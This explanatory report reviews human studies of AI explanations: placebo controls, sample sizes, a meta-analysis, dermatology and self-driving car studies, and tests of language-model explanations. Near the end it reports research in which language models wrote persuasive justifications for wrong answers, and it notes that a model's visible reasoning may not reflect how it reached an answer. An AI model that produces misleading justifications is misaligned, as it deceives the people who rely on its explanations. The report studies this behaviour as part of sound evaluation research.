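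These numbers are weaker evidence than they look. Three of the five studies had only three conditions to rank, so a random guess is exactly right one time in six and gets a positive score half the time. The study of advice for refused loan applicants checked whether the models, like people, were less willing to follow advice that required bigger changes. It did not compare the models' rankings with people's. The study of film recommendations is better evidence, with six conditions and an average of 0.76.

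Agreement was least reliable when people's results differed little between explanations. In a study where healthcare professionals used explanations to improve a model, average agreement was 0.57, and two of the three Claude models scored −0.5. On a text classification task, the models did so well unaided that explanations could hardly help them, so Kenny and colleagues left that task out of the average. They advise using the method where the explanations are very different and the effects are likely to be large, but large effects are also the easiest to find with few people.

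A model can also rank conditions correctly but badly misestimate how often people rely on an AI. Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, compared models with 50 people who had read the beginning of an AI's answer and decided whether to rely on it or look the answer up. The answers varied in subject and in how certain they sounded. One model ranked the conditions much as people did (a correlation of 0.87), but its reliance rates differed from people's by 30.9 percentage points on average. The most accurate model was still off by 22.5 points.

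That model's estimates of how much reliance differed between subjects, such as mathematics and law, were also off by 8.3 points on average. Assuming no difference would have given an error of 4.6 points, and Wang and Hu estimate that repeating the study with new people would give an error of about 3.5 points. They tested only open models with up to 72 billion parameters. These are much weaker than the leading models of late 2026, so newer models may do better. *Lost in Simulation* (2026), which compared simulated users of an AI agent with people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, also concludes that simulated users are unreliable substitutes for people.

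Simulated participants seem most useful for testing a questionnaire before real participants answer it. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) generates 50 imaginary people, each with a biography, and has them answer a draft questionnaire. The researchers then read the reasoning behind the answers to find questions that different groups interpret differently. If half of the imaginary loan officers took "Is this application risky?" to mean risky for the customer, the bank could reword the question at almost no cost. Suh and colleagues would still give a paper with only simulated participants a 0, because no real person used the explanation.

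### What each comparison group isolates

Suppose loan officers make the right decision on 81% of applications when they see the network's recommendation and an explanation. The bank can't tell what the explanation contributed without knowing how officers do in other conditions. It could assign officers at random to four groups, with these invented results:

| Group | What the officers see besides the application | Right decisions |
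|---|---|---|
| No AI | Nothing | 72% |
| AI without explanation | The recommendation | 79% |
| AI with placebo | The recommendation and "The network considered all the details of this application" | 81% |
| AI with explanation | The recommendation and the attribution scores | 81% |

The gain over no AI is 9 points, of which 7 come from the recommendation alone and 2 from adding an explanation. The placebo explanation, which carries no information about the model, did just as well as the real one. Comparing the two separates the effect of an explanation's content from the effect of showing any explanation, and here the content contributed nothing. The extra 2 points may have come from officers reading the application more slowly when there was more text on the screen.

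A study that compares only people who have no AI with people who have both its advice and an explanation can't separate the effect of the explanation from that of the advice. Amarasinghe and colleagues criticise a well-known study of SHAP for this. In it, five anaesthetists anticipated low blood oxygen during surgery better with an AI's risk estimates and explanations than with neither. This result supports using the AI, but the estimates might have worked equally well without the explanations.

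The no-AI group makes no sense in a forward simulation, because participants are predicting the AI's output. The bank would compare officers who see the application and the explanation with officers who see only the application, and would add a placebo group if it could.

Amarasinghe and colleagues also included conditions with random and irrelevant explanations. Unlike a placebo sentence, random attribution scores look exactly like real ones, so officers who do equally well with real and random scores are probably not using them. But random scores can also mislead officers, so if they do better with real scores than random ones, the real scores may be helpful or merely less harmful. *Beyond Satisfaction* therefore treats random and false explanations as generally unsuitable for a baseline. A bank that uses them should also keep the group without explanations.

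### Two placebo experiments

The idea of placebo explanations comes from a 1978 study in which the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues found that people would accept an empty excuse for a small inconvenience. Eiband and colleagues later found that placebo explanations raised trust in a nutrition app about as much as real ones. In two experiments published in 2025, University of Tulsa researchers tested whether they also help people learn.

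*Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) taught chess tactics to people recruited online. Participants solved up to ten practice puzzles, and an assistant recommended a move whenever they made a mistake. One group saw only the move, a second also saw a placebo explanation such as "This move is the most advantageous", and a third saw the move with an informative explanation such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn". Everyone then attempted five test puzzles without help.

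Participants scored higher by being faster and using fewer moves. In the test, the average score was 0.129 after informative explanations, 0.110 after no explanations and 0.102 after placebo explanations. Only the difference between informative and placebo explanations was statistically significant. During practice, the placebo group had scored significantly higher than the group without explanations, 0.130 to 0.119, so the placebos would have looked useful if the experiment had ended after practice. Satisfaction ratings did not differ significantly between the groups.

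The test results are based on only 70 people (20 without explanations and 25 in each of the other groups), because Shymanski and colleagues discarded 163 of the 371 test attempts as unfinished, too slow or too full of mistakes. Discarding attempts could hide an effect, since a bad explanation may have made someone give up. Unlike the group without explanations, the other groups also saw the rest of the screen blur for a moment whenever an explanation appeared, which may have annoyed them.

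The other experiment, in *Beyond Satisfaction*, was larger, with 189 people in three equal groups. Participants chose the age at which imaginary people should claim their US Social Security pensions to receive the most money over their lifetimes. The placebo explanation, "Filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run", only restated the answer. The informative explanation was that the person would live long and should file later to get larger monthly payments. After ten practice scenarios, participants did ten more without help.

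| Group | People | Average error in the test |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 63 | 2.87 years |
| Placebo explanation | 63 | 3.05 years |
| Informative explanation | 63 | 2.52 years |

Informative explanations clearly beat empty (placebo) ones. Their advantage over no explanation fell just short of significance when measured by error (p = 0.07), but was significant when measured by the bonuses participants earned for accuracy. Participants were about equally satisfied with the assistant whether its explanations were informative or empty.

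The paper also concludes that placebos and no explanation were equivalent, meaning that their average errors differed by less than half a year. That margin is too wide, because the informative explanations beat no explanation by only 0.35 years and so could also count as equivalent to it.

In both experiments, the researchers wrote the explanations themselves, and the informative ones taught participants about chess or pensions rather than the inner workings of a neural network. The results show that a placebo group can reveal whether an explanation's content matters, but not that SHAP or any other automatic method would do better than a placebo.

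### How many people

The number of participants needed depends on the size of the effect the bank wants to detect. Researchers express this size as the standardised mean difference, *d*. Suppose officers predict the network's decision on 20 applications, and their scores have a standard deviation of 3. If officers with explanations average 14.5 correct predictions and officers without them average 13, *d* is (14.5 − 13) ÷ 3 = 0.5.

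Even if the true difference is 0.5 standard deviations, the measured difference will vary by chance between experiments. The typical size of this variation, called the standard error, is about √(2/*n*) with *n* people in each group. By convention, a result is statistically significant if a difference at least that large would appear less than 5% of the time when there is no real effect, which means the measured difference must be at least 1.96 standard errors.

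If the true difference were exactly 1.96 standard errors, about half of all experiments would fall below the threshold by bad luck. Researchers usually want at least an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, which they call 80% power. For that, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger:

*d* = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(2/*n*)

Solving for *n* gives the number of people in each group:

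*n* = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*² = 15.68 / *d*²

| *d* | Extra right predictions out of 20 | People in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.7 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 63 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 392 |
| 0.09 | 0.27 | about 1,940 |

The last row uses the pooled effect of 0.09 from the experiments in the next section. Halving the effect quadruples the number of people needed, so a bank that expects a small benefit needs a very large sample.

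With only 20 people in each group, an experiment would detect a true effect of 0.5 about one time in three. In groups that small, a difference has to be at least 0.6 to be significant, so every significant result would exaggerate the true effect. If researchers publish mainly significant results, readers will think that explanations work better than they do.

The bank should base *d* on the smallest improvement that would justify the cost of the explanations, not on the result of an earlier small study, which may be exaggerated. Peters and Carman note that a very large sample can make a trivial difference statistically significant, so the bank should also check whether the difference is large enough to matter.

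The formula covers one comparison between two groups. Three groups allow three comparisons, which gives more chances of a false positive. The simplest correction divides the 5% by three, which raises 1.96 to 2.39 and the number of people per group from 63 to 84. The pension experiment's 63 people per group are therefore slightly too few to detect an effect of 0.5 reliably in all three comparisons.

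If officers are scarce, the bank can test each one both with and without explanations. The more consistent the officers are, the fewer the bank needs. If the correlation between their two scores is 0.5, it needs about 32 officers in total to detect an effect of 0.5, instead of 126. But an officer who sees the explanations first may remember what she learned from them when she works without them. Half the officers should start without explanations, so the bank can check whether the order mattered.

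Giving each officer more applications makes each officer's score more precise, but it isn't a substitute for recruiting more officers. If 20 officers each judge 100 applications, they produce 2,000 decisions, but two unusually careful officers would affect 200 of them. An analysis that treats the 2,000 decisions as independent will make the result look much more certain than it is.

### How often published studies fall short

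Most researchers don't explain how they chose their sample size. Peters and Carman found no justification in 194 of the 220 studies they reviewed (88%), even though they counted practical reasons such as a limited budget as justification. Of the 126 purely quantitative studies, 111 did not report a power analysis, a calculation like the one above. Studies that gave a reason for their sample size tended to have more participants, though a sample can be large enough without a stated reason.

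Researchers often drew broad conclusions anyway. Peters and Carman found claims about people or users in general in 150 of the studies (68%), and 127 of those 150 gave no reason for their sample size. They counted a study even if it had only one such sentence, such as "users prefer shorter explanations", and the rest of the paper was careful. Quantitative studies with broad claims did not have significantly larger samples than those without, although they did when Peters and Carman left out papers that had not yet passed peer review.

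Pičulin and colleagues analysed 607 papers with user studies and concluded that most of the studies fall short on comparison with a baseline or placebo explanation, reproducibility, and discussion of their limitations. They also found that the participants and tasks usually bore little resemblance to real users and applications. These flaws are a more serious problem for the field than the 0.7% figure, because more studies like these would raise the percentage without showing whether explanations work.

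### What to report

Peters and Carman ask authors to justify their sample size, report participants' relevant background and state how far the results apply. A reviewer needs somewhat more than that to judge a human test:

- **Claim and measure:** what the explanation is supposed to achieve, for whom, and which result would count against it.
- **Participants:** how many took part, how the researchers found and paid them, what they knew about the subject and about AI, and whether they knew the authors.
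- **Exclusions:** how many people or answers the researchers removed from each group, why, and whether they set the rule in advance.
- **Comparison:** what each group saw, word for word where possible, and how the researchers assigned people to groups.
- **Task:** how many cases each person judged, how often the AI was right on them, and how the task differed from the real one.
- **Sample size:** the effect the researchers wanted to detect, why they chose it, and the calculation, or the practical limit that prevented a larger sample.
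- **Results:** the average, spread and uncertainty for every measure, including those that showed no difference.

The conclusion should claim no more than these details support. Peters and Carman suggest using the past tense and naming the people tested. "Explanations help loan officers understand AI" would become "The 63 officers at our bank who saw attribution scores predicted 1.5 more of the network's 20 decisions than the 63 who did not."

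## What human tests of explanations have found

On average, people have made only slightly better decisions with an AI's advice and an explanation than with the advice alone. The best evidence for this is *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many experiments into one estimate. Combining them helps because many of the experiments are too small to detect a modest effect on their own.

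### How Haag chose the experiments

Haag searched three databases, including Scopus, for papers that combined terms for XAI, a type of explanation and a user study. The search found 786 unique records, and Haag read 221 in full. Following citations to and from the relevant papers led to another 223. Twenty-seven articles containing 33 studies met all the criteria.

Haag found 10 of the 27 articles by searching databases and the other 17 through citations, even though the search terms included "user study", "human evaluation" and "online experiment". This is another reason to doubt Suh and colleagues' count, which relied on a shorter list of phrases.

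In every study, participants made decisions that had a right and a wrong answer. One group received an AI's recommendation with a feature attribution, a counterfactual or an example-based explanation. Another group received either no help or the AI's recommendation without an explanation. Haag left out experiments in which the same people worked under several conditions.

Of 235 articles with a relevant experiment and a measure of people's performance, Haag rejected 82 (35%) because they had no suitable comparison group. This was the most common reason for rejection. Haag excluded another eight because they lacked a necessary standard deviation and their authors did not reply to a request for it.

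### Most of the gain comes from the AI

Haag made two comparisons, with differences in standard deviations:

| Comparison | Participants | Average difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with explanations, against no AI | about 4,589 | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| AI with explanations, against AI without them | 7,706 | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |

If people's accuracy on a task has a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, people with AI and explanations would average about 8 points higher than people with no AI, and a little over 1 point higher than people with AI but no explanations. A randomly chosen person with AI and explanations would do better than a randomly chosen person with no AI about 64% of the time, and better than one with AI but no explanations about 52.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance.

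Only the second comparison isolates the effect of the explanation, because both groups had the AI's recommendation. In the first comparison, as in the study of SHAP and anaesthetists, the AI's advice alone could have produced the gain.

Even the second comparison doesn't show that the content of the explanations helped, because none of the comparison groups saw a placebo explanation. They saw the recommendation alone or, in some studies, with a confidence score.

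Results varied between experiments by more than chance would produce. Haag estimates that real differences between the experiments account for about half of the variation in the second comparison, and most of this came from five unusual results out of 68. Without those five, the average effect was small, at 0.10, and the share of variation not due to chance fell to 15%.

### Smaller effects in better-run studies

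An experiment can exaggerate an effect if, for instance, the researchers drop participants after assigning them to groups. Haag rated each study with the Cochrane risk-of-bias tool, a standard checklist from medical research. Seventeen studies had a low risk of bias, twelve raised some concerns and four had a high risk. The most common problem was missing information about how the researchers assigned participants to groups.

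| Risk of bias | Effect of adding explanations to AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| Some concerns | 0.11 | −0.04 to 0.25 |
| High | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |

The differences between the three groups were statistically significant (p = 0.02). When Haag removed the high-risk studies, the overall effect fell from 0.09 to 0.07 and was no longer significant. The low-risk studies alone are compatible with both no benefit and a benefit of 0.14, which is still small.

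The trend depends heavily on the four high-risk studies. The published results for the middle group also contain an error. Haag reports a p-value of 0.02, but the interval includes zero, which is impossible with a p-value below 0.05. The ratings are somewhat lenient, because Haag rated a study as low risk if its only fault was not publishing a plan in advance, which few researchers in this field do.

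A test for publication bias found no sign that researchers had withheld disappointing results. An earlier meta-analysis of only nine articles, from 2022, also found a small but not statistically significant effect of explanations over AI alone.

### Explanation types and missing studies

Feature attributions improved performance by 0.11 (0.02 to 0.19), example-based explanations by 0.07 (−0.14 to 0.27) and counterfactuals by −0.02 (−0.26 to 0.21). Only the result for attributions is significant, but the differences between the types could easily be due to chance (p = 0.49), so attributions aren't necessarily the best type.

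Haag concludes that the type of explanation does not systematically affect performance, which slightly overstates the evidence. The interval for counterfactuals is wide enough to include both a harmful effect and one twice the overall average, so Haag could have missed a real difference between types.

Haag suggests that an explanation's usefulness depends on how well it fits the task. A counterfactual might help someone explore what would change a decision but slow down someone who has to sort cases quickly. The meta-analysis could not test this idea, and most of the experiments did not report how accurate the explanations were or how much participants knew about AI.

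Haag's averages exclude 15 articles in which people predicted the model's output, so the 0.09 is not evidence about forward simulation. They also exclude 19 articles that gave people no explanation during the task, though some gave one afterwards to help people learn for the next task. Experiments in which people estimated a value on a continuous scale, such as a house price, are also left out. The meta-analysis does not cover decision time, mental effort or whether people's confidence matched their accuracy.

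### Lay people and doctors given wrong advice

Explanations can help some people and mislead others even when their average effect is close to zero. Three studies that MIT publicised between August and November 2026 give some idea of when each happens.

For the first, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested lay people and doctors on photographs of skin. The figures below come from this preprint. *Nature Medicine* published the study under a new title in August 2026, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*.

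The 623 lay participants judged whether moles were harmless or melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. Each person saw 12 images and made two decisions about each, one with an AI's help and one without. The researchers chose the images so that the AI classified ten correctly and two incorrectly. The AI's help took one of four forms: a prediction with a confidence score and no explanation, a heatmap, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation by the language model GPT-4V.

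With the AI, average accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8%. That is still below the AI's own 83.3%. The changes, in percentage points, depended on whether the AI was right:

| Type of help | All images | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | +4.8 | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heatmap | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 |

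Explanations that helped people more when the AI was right also hurt them more when it was wrong. This is what would happen if explanations made people follow the AI more often without making them better at judging when it was right. The written explanations look best overall only because the AI was right five times as often as it was wrong.

If people reacted the same way to an AI that was right half the time, its advice would lower their accuracy by about 3 points without an explanation and about 4 with a written one. The written explanations would stop being better than none once the AI's accuracy fell below about 58%:

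4.8 × 0.58 ≈ 6.5 × 0.42

A written explanation adds 4.8 to the gain when the AI is right (13.4 − 8.6) and 6.5 to the loss when the AI is wrong (21.1 − 14.6).

Overall, the differences between the four types of help were not statistically significant. But when the AI was wrong, written explanations did significantly more harm than no explanation (p = 0.035).

The written explanations could mislead people when the AI was wrong. In one case, the AI mistook an unusual but harmless mole for melanoma, and the explanation read "The shape of one half does not match the other half". Asymmetry is a real warning sign of melanoma, and the mole looked irregular, so a lay person had little reason to object. Participants also gained more from written explanations than from heatmaps or similar images when dermatologists had rated the explanations as poor and the AI was right.

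The 153 primary care doctors had a much harder task. They typed up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 cases, drawn from 34 skin conditions. Without AI, their first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time. AI raised their accuracy by 21.5 percentage points. The gain was 25.8 points without an explanation and 17.7 with a written one.

In an MIT News article, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe (2026) says that clinicians performed best with only the prediction. They did on average, but the 8.1-point gap between no explanation and a written one could be due to chance (p = 0.27).

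When the AI was wrong, the doctors' accuracy hardly changed, whichever explanation they saw. Xu and colleagues call the doctors resilient, but people who are right 11.5% of the time have very little accuracy to lose. Each doctor saw two or three wrong predictions, only about 380 in total. If the doctors were as accurate on those cases as on the rest, wrong advice could have turned roughly 40 correct answers into wrong ones. A doctor who replaced her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong one would also be no less accurate.

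A comparison of the doctors with 320 medical students gives better support for the role of expertise, because both groups did the same task. The students relied more on the AI, whether it was right or wrong. After adjusting for other factors, Xu and colleagues found that the share who were right only when the AI was right was 6.7 percentage points higher among students than among doctors (p = 0.037).

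The AI influenced doctors too. Some participants saw its suggestion before giving any answer of their own. Among doctors who saw written explanations, this raised by 19 points the share who were right only when the AI was right. Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's. However, the order made no significant difference to accuracy in the second round, so the reason to follow this advice is to catch errors rather than to be right more often overall.

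### Predicting what a self-driving car will do

The safety driver of a self-driving car needs to know what the car will do next. Researchers at MIT and the self-driving company Motional developed CW-Net (Concept-Wrapper Network) to explain this in phrases such as "close to cyclist".

A self-driving car's planner is the software that chooses a path from the sensor data. MIT AeroAstro's *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* describes how the researchers put CW-Net in the middle of a neural network planner. CW-Net turns the network's internal values into concepts, which the last part of the planner has to use to choose the path. The concepts on the driver's display are therefore part of how the planner decides, not a post-hoc explanation.

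*Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026) describes two cases from the road tests. In one, the car kept stopping near a traffic cone. The safety driver thought the cone was the reason, but the car still stopped after the researchers removed it. The display showed that the planner was reacting to a stopped vehicle that did not exist. This correctly explained the planner's behavior, which was what the driver needed to know.

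In the other case, the car stopped for a cyclist, and the driver assumed the planner had responded to the cyclist. CW-Net showed that it had not, and that a backup safety system had applied the brakes. After noticing this, the driver took more care around the cyclist.

These cases are a good argument for the method, but they don't compare drivers who had the display with drivers who didn't. To make a comparison, the researchers ran tests online. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2024), the preprint on CW-Net, reports testing 120 people, with generic text as a comparison, much like a placebo. The researchers measured how far participants agreed with the driver's mistaken belief about the car, and concluded that the explanations improved people's understanding.

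This measure is close to what the explanation already says, so someone who reads "approaching stopped vehicle" has almost been told that the cone is not the reason. Predicting what the car will do in a new situation is a stronger test. The version published in *Nature* in September 2026 includes larger online studies of this kind that use real driving situations from Las Vegas. MIT AeroAstro reports that the explanations significantly improved participants' predictions, but doesn't say by how much.

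Tomov, who works at Motional and helped lead the research, also notes that the planner in the road tests was an early experimental version with "notable gaps". Drivers have more mistaken beliefs for an explanation to correct when a planner has strange faults, so CW-Net might help them less in a car that behaves as they expect.

### When AI advice makes a team less accurate

The third MIT study, *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), is mainly a mathematical model of how people combine an AI's advice with their own judgement. The model suggests what a useful explanation would have to do, although the study did not compare explanations.

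Suppose a loan officer thinks an applicant will miss payments because her debts are high. The network also predicts missed payments, and the officer becomes more confident. But if the network relied on the same debts, the officer has counted one piece of evidence twice, a mistake psychologists call correlation neglect.

The model represents the evidence on each side as a number, positive if it favours one answer and negative if it favours the other. The officer adds the network's number to her own after multiplying it by her trust in the network. With full trust (1), she gives it as much weight as her own evidence. If she ignores any overlap, the probability that her final decision is right is

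Φ[(*H* + *tA*) ÷ √(2(*H* + *t*²*A* + 2*tλA*))]

where *H* and *A* measure how informative the officer's and the network's evidence is, *t* is her trust, and *λ* is the share of the network's evidence that she already has. Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which turns the result into a probability. Without the network, the probability is Φ(√(*H*/2)).

Take an officer with *H* = 1, who is right 76% of the time alone, and a weak network with *A* = 1/3, which is right 66% of the time. If she already has all of the network's evidence (*λ* = 1) and trusts it fully, the formula gives

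Φ[(1 + 1/3) ÷ √(2(1 + 1/3 + 2/3))] = Φ(0.67) ≈ 75%

The officer does slightly worse with the network than the 76% she scores without it. A perfectly rational officer would have noticed that the network added no useful information and stayed at 76%.

The loss is small. By the formula, an officer with full trust who double-counts does at most about 1.4 percentage points worse than she would alone, whatever the values of *H*, *A* and *λ*. She can lose more than that only if she trusts the network too much. Distrusting it reduces the harm when the network is weak and mostly repeats what she knows, but wastes good advice when it is strong.

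At the other extreme, a very accurate network does better alone than with the officer, because she sometimes overrules it when it is right. A rational officer would never make the team less accurate than the network alone. Between the two extremes, the officer and the network are more accurate together than either is alone, and this range shrinks as their evidence overlaps more.

Kong and colleagues applied the model to data from ChatBench, an experiment in which people answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with an AI's help. The analysis covers 2,199 pairs of answers from 315 people. Accuracy rose from 61.2% to 82.4% with AI.

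| AI model | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.4% | 85.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8b | 78.7% | 79.5% |

People with GPT-4o did significantly worse than GPT-4o alone. The difference with Llama was not statistically significant. Participants gave the AI's evidence only about 28% of the weight a rational person would have given it. Kong and colleagues calculated that a rule with better-calibrated trust would have raised accuracy with GPT-4o by 2.6 points, to 87.7%. With Llama, the same rule was 1.4 points less accurate than the participants.

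The data provide little evidence about harm from double-counting. At the level of trust participants showed, the model predicts harm only if they already had more than about 86% of the AI's evidence, but the estimated overlap was 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama. The data also rule out the assumption that participants ignored the overlap completely.

The model implies that an explanation could help the bank's loan officer by showing her which evidence the network used. If she saw that its prediction was based on debts she had already considered, she could avoid counting them twice. Nobody has tested this on ChatBench, and in the model, a bare recommendation and a written explanation are equivalent.

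### When explanations help

The user's prior knowledge is the best-supported factor, mainly because the medical students and doctors in the skin-disease study did the same task. Xu told MIT News that a clinician compares an explanation with a diagnosis already in mind, while a lay person may use it to form an opinion.

Other evidence suggests that experts can benefit from explanations. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reports that 76 dermatologists scored 79.9% when they used AI without explanations and 82.7% when explanations were added. The effect, 0.29 standard deviations, is about three times Haag's average. But 20 of the dermatologists did worse with explanations. Also, all 76 worked under both conditions, and Haag excluded studies with that design.

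Expertise doesn't reliably protect people from wrong advice. *Local Deployment of Open-Weight Language Models in Dermatology* cites a randomised study in which clinicians' diagnostic accuracy fell by 11.3% when they saw predictions from a systematically biased AI. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) summarises research in which almost every type of explanation changed how much weight clinicians gave to AI advice, but did not necessarily make them better at telling right advice from wrong.

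Being able to check an explanation probably matters too, but there is less evidence for this. Removing the traffic cone checked the explanation and settled the question. In the FCA's lending experiment, the error participants caught most often was the only one they could check. When using Llama, the ChatBench participants did better than a rule based only on their confidence and the AI's accuracy on each question. Kong and colleagues think this was because participants could read Llama's answer and judge its reasoning.

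In the skin-disease study, wrong advice lowered lay people's accuracy more when it came with similar images to compare with the mole than when it came with no explanation. They probably didn't know which features to compare, so a checkable explanation may not be enough.

None of these experiments varied only how easily people could check an explanation. The bank could run such an experiment by showing two groups of loan officers the same attribution scores and giving only one group the applicant's original documents. If the officers with documents caught more of the network's errors, the bank should repeat the comparison without the scores to check whether the documents alone explained the improvement.

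The evidence is weakest on whether explanations help people more with prediction than with decisions. There is good reason to expect that they do, because an explanation describes the model and so is directly relevant to what it will do next. To make a better decision, a person also has to work out when the model is wrong, and explanations did not measurably help the fraud analysts do that. The CW-Net results and Haag's small average effect for decisions both fit this account.

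But CW-Net differs from most of the methods in Haag's meta-analysis in other ways, any of which could explain the better result. Its explanations are part of the planner and use familiar concepts, and the researchers tested them on a car with surprising faults. Prediction isn't easy either, since many of Baer and colleagues' participants did little better than chance even with perfect heatmaps. A fair comparison would give people the same explanations of the same model and ask half to predict its output and half to make the decision themselves.

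## Testing explanations of language models

Suppose the bank replaces its neural network with a language model, which reads the woman's application, refuses the loan and adds a paragraph explaining the refusal by her debts. The model generates that paragraph as it does any other text, one likely word after another, so the paragraph may not describe the computation that led to the refusal.

A language model can even justify an answer it didn't produce. In *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful* (2024), researchers gave models wrong answers and asked for explanations. The models often reframed the question or picked out favourable details, and their explanations made the wrong answers look right to people and to other language models. Agreement between the human raters was poor, so the size of the effect on people is uncertain. The explanations can't have described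 how the models reached the answers, because the researchers had supplied those answers.

Researchers might test three things: the written explanation, the visible reasoning that many models write out before they answer, and tools that label or translate a model's internal activity. An applicant would usually see only the written explanation, while the internal tools are mostly for specialists.

### Written explanations of puzzles and arguments

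*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that research on written explanations has mostly studied trust and reliance, and has rarely examined whether the explanations help people make better decisions. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in Human-AI Collaboration*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured decisions in three experiments, mostly on people with a background in science or engineering.

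Two of the experiments used RAVEN puzzles, in which the participant works out the pattern in a grid of shapes and picks the missing panel from eight options. In the first, 27 people answered each puzzle three times: alone, after seeing an AI's answer, and after also seeing an explanation. The explanation was either text from the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet or a heatmap from DCNet, a network built for visual puzzles.

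| Stage | Right answers | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| With the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| With the explanation too | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The explanations made people more confident but no more accurate, averaged across text and heatmaps. Participants had committed to an answer twice before they saw an explanation, which probably made them less willing to change their minds than people who see everything at once.

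The second experiment avoided that problem by giving people only one chance to answer each of ten puzzles. It split 100 people into five groups of 20. One group worked without AI help and got 24.6% right. The other four saw an AI's answer, either by itself or with a written explanation, a heatmap or the probability of each option. The AI was right on six of the ten puzzles. Average accuracy in these four groups ranged from 53.5% to 60.5%, with no significant differences between them.

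Cohen and colleagues also counted how often people recovered from the AI's errors by rejecting a wrong answer and choosing the right one. People who saw written explanations did so 16.2% of the time (13 of 80 cases), and people who saw probabilities did so 37.5% of the time (30 of 80). Each group had 20 people, who each saw four wrong answers. Unlike relative self-reliance, this rate doesn't show whether the AI led anyone to abandon a right answer, because participants didn't answer on their own first.

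### Why the conclusion changed

*The Persuasion Paradox*, the first version of the paper, claimed that "fluent explanations systematically increase user confidence and reliance on AI", as quoted in SmarterArticles' blog post *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026). In a revision posted on 18 August 2026, the team retitled the paper and removed the word "persuasion". The revision kept the 16.2% and 37.5% figures, but reported no significant difference in recovery between the four groups with AI (p = 0.055) and concluded that no single kind of support works best for every task.

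The p-value of 5.5% is just above the usual 5% threshold. A p-value of 4.9% would have been almost equally weak evidence, so the revision is right to leave the question open. The result also doesn't show that explanations and probabilities work equally well, because a test with groups of 20 can reliably detect only very large effects. The team did no power analysis beforehand.

The design is a more serious problem than the p-value. Claude supplied the answers for the group with written explanations, and DCNet supplied them for the group with probabilities. The team chose ten puzzles separately for each group so that each AI would be right on six. The puzzles that Claude got wrong may have been harder for people than the ones DCNet got wrong. So even a significant difference would not have shown that people catch more errors when they see a probability instead of an explanation. To show that,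 both groups would have to see the same answers to the same puzzles.

DCNet's probabilities contained useful information. Cohen and colleagues calculated that accuracy would have risen from 60.5% to 69.5% if a program had accepted DCNet's answer whenever its two highest probabilities were more than 10 percentage points apart, and used the participant's answer otherwise. This suggests that participants made poor use of the probabilities, but the calculation reuses the same 20 people's answers, so it needs to be confirmed on a new group.

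### When a written explanation helped

In the third experiment, 80 people answered ten logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. This time one model, ChatGPT-5, supplied the answers for all four groups. It was again right on 60% of the questions each person saw.

| What people saw with the AI's answer | Agreed when AI was right | Recovered when AI was wrong | Right overall |
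|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Explanation written by experts | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Explanation written by ChatGPT-5 | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The group given ChatGPT-5's explanations was significantly more accurate than every other group, and was the only one to beat the AI's own accuracy of 60%. Its members followed more of the AI's right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones, so a greater willingness to follow the AI can't explain the whole gain. They still left more than half of the AI's errors uncorrected.

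The evidence on recovery is weaker than Cohen and colleagues indicate. They report the same test statistic, 22.30, for recovery and accuracy, which is probably a copying error. In the puzzle experiment, a slightly larger gap between the best and worst recovery rates gave a statistic of only 7.59.

The explanations may also have helped by telling participants about the options the AI didn't choose. The team's prompt asked ChatGPT-5 for a sentence or two on every answer option, so participants may have read a good case for the right option even when the model chose a wrong one. A bank could similarly have its language model write the arguments for both approving and refusing each loan.

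An early version of the paper suggested that people can easily follow a written argument about a written question, but have to translate a written explanation of a visual puzzle back into shapes. That is plausible. LSAT readers can also check each claim against the passage, but they could check the expert explanations just as easily, and those helped much less. The experiments can't show whether the task made the difference, because the model and the style of explanation changed along with it.

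The tasks also differed in where the probabilities came from. DCNet's came from its internal calculations, whereas ChatGPT-5 wrote its own when asked, and these were often very high whether its answer was right or wrong. People can't use a probability to spot errors if it is 95% for nearly every answer.

iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* describes another study, whose task is more like screening loan applications. Evaluators assessed real entries to a social impact competition run through MIT Solve. A language model's recommendations improved their decisions. Adding a written explanation made them more likely to follow the recommendations and less likely to challenge wrong advice, but did not improve their decisions.

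### Reading the model's reasoning

*Position* classes a model's visible reasoning as a post-hoc explanation, alongside feature attribution, even though the reasoning looks like a record of how the model reached its answer. The reasoning can influence the answer, because the model processes its own earlier text as it writes. However, the model can also use information that it never writes down.

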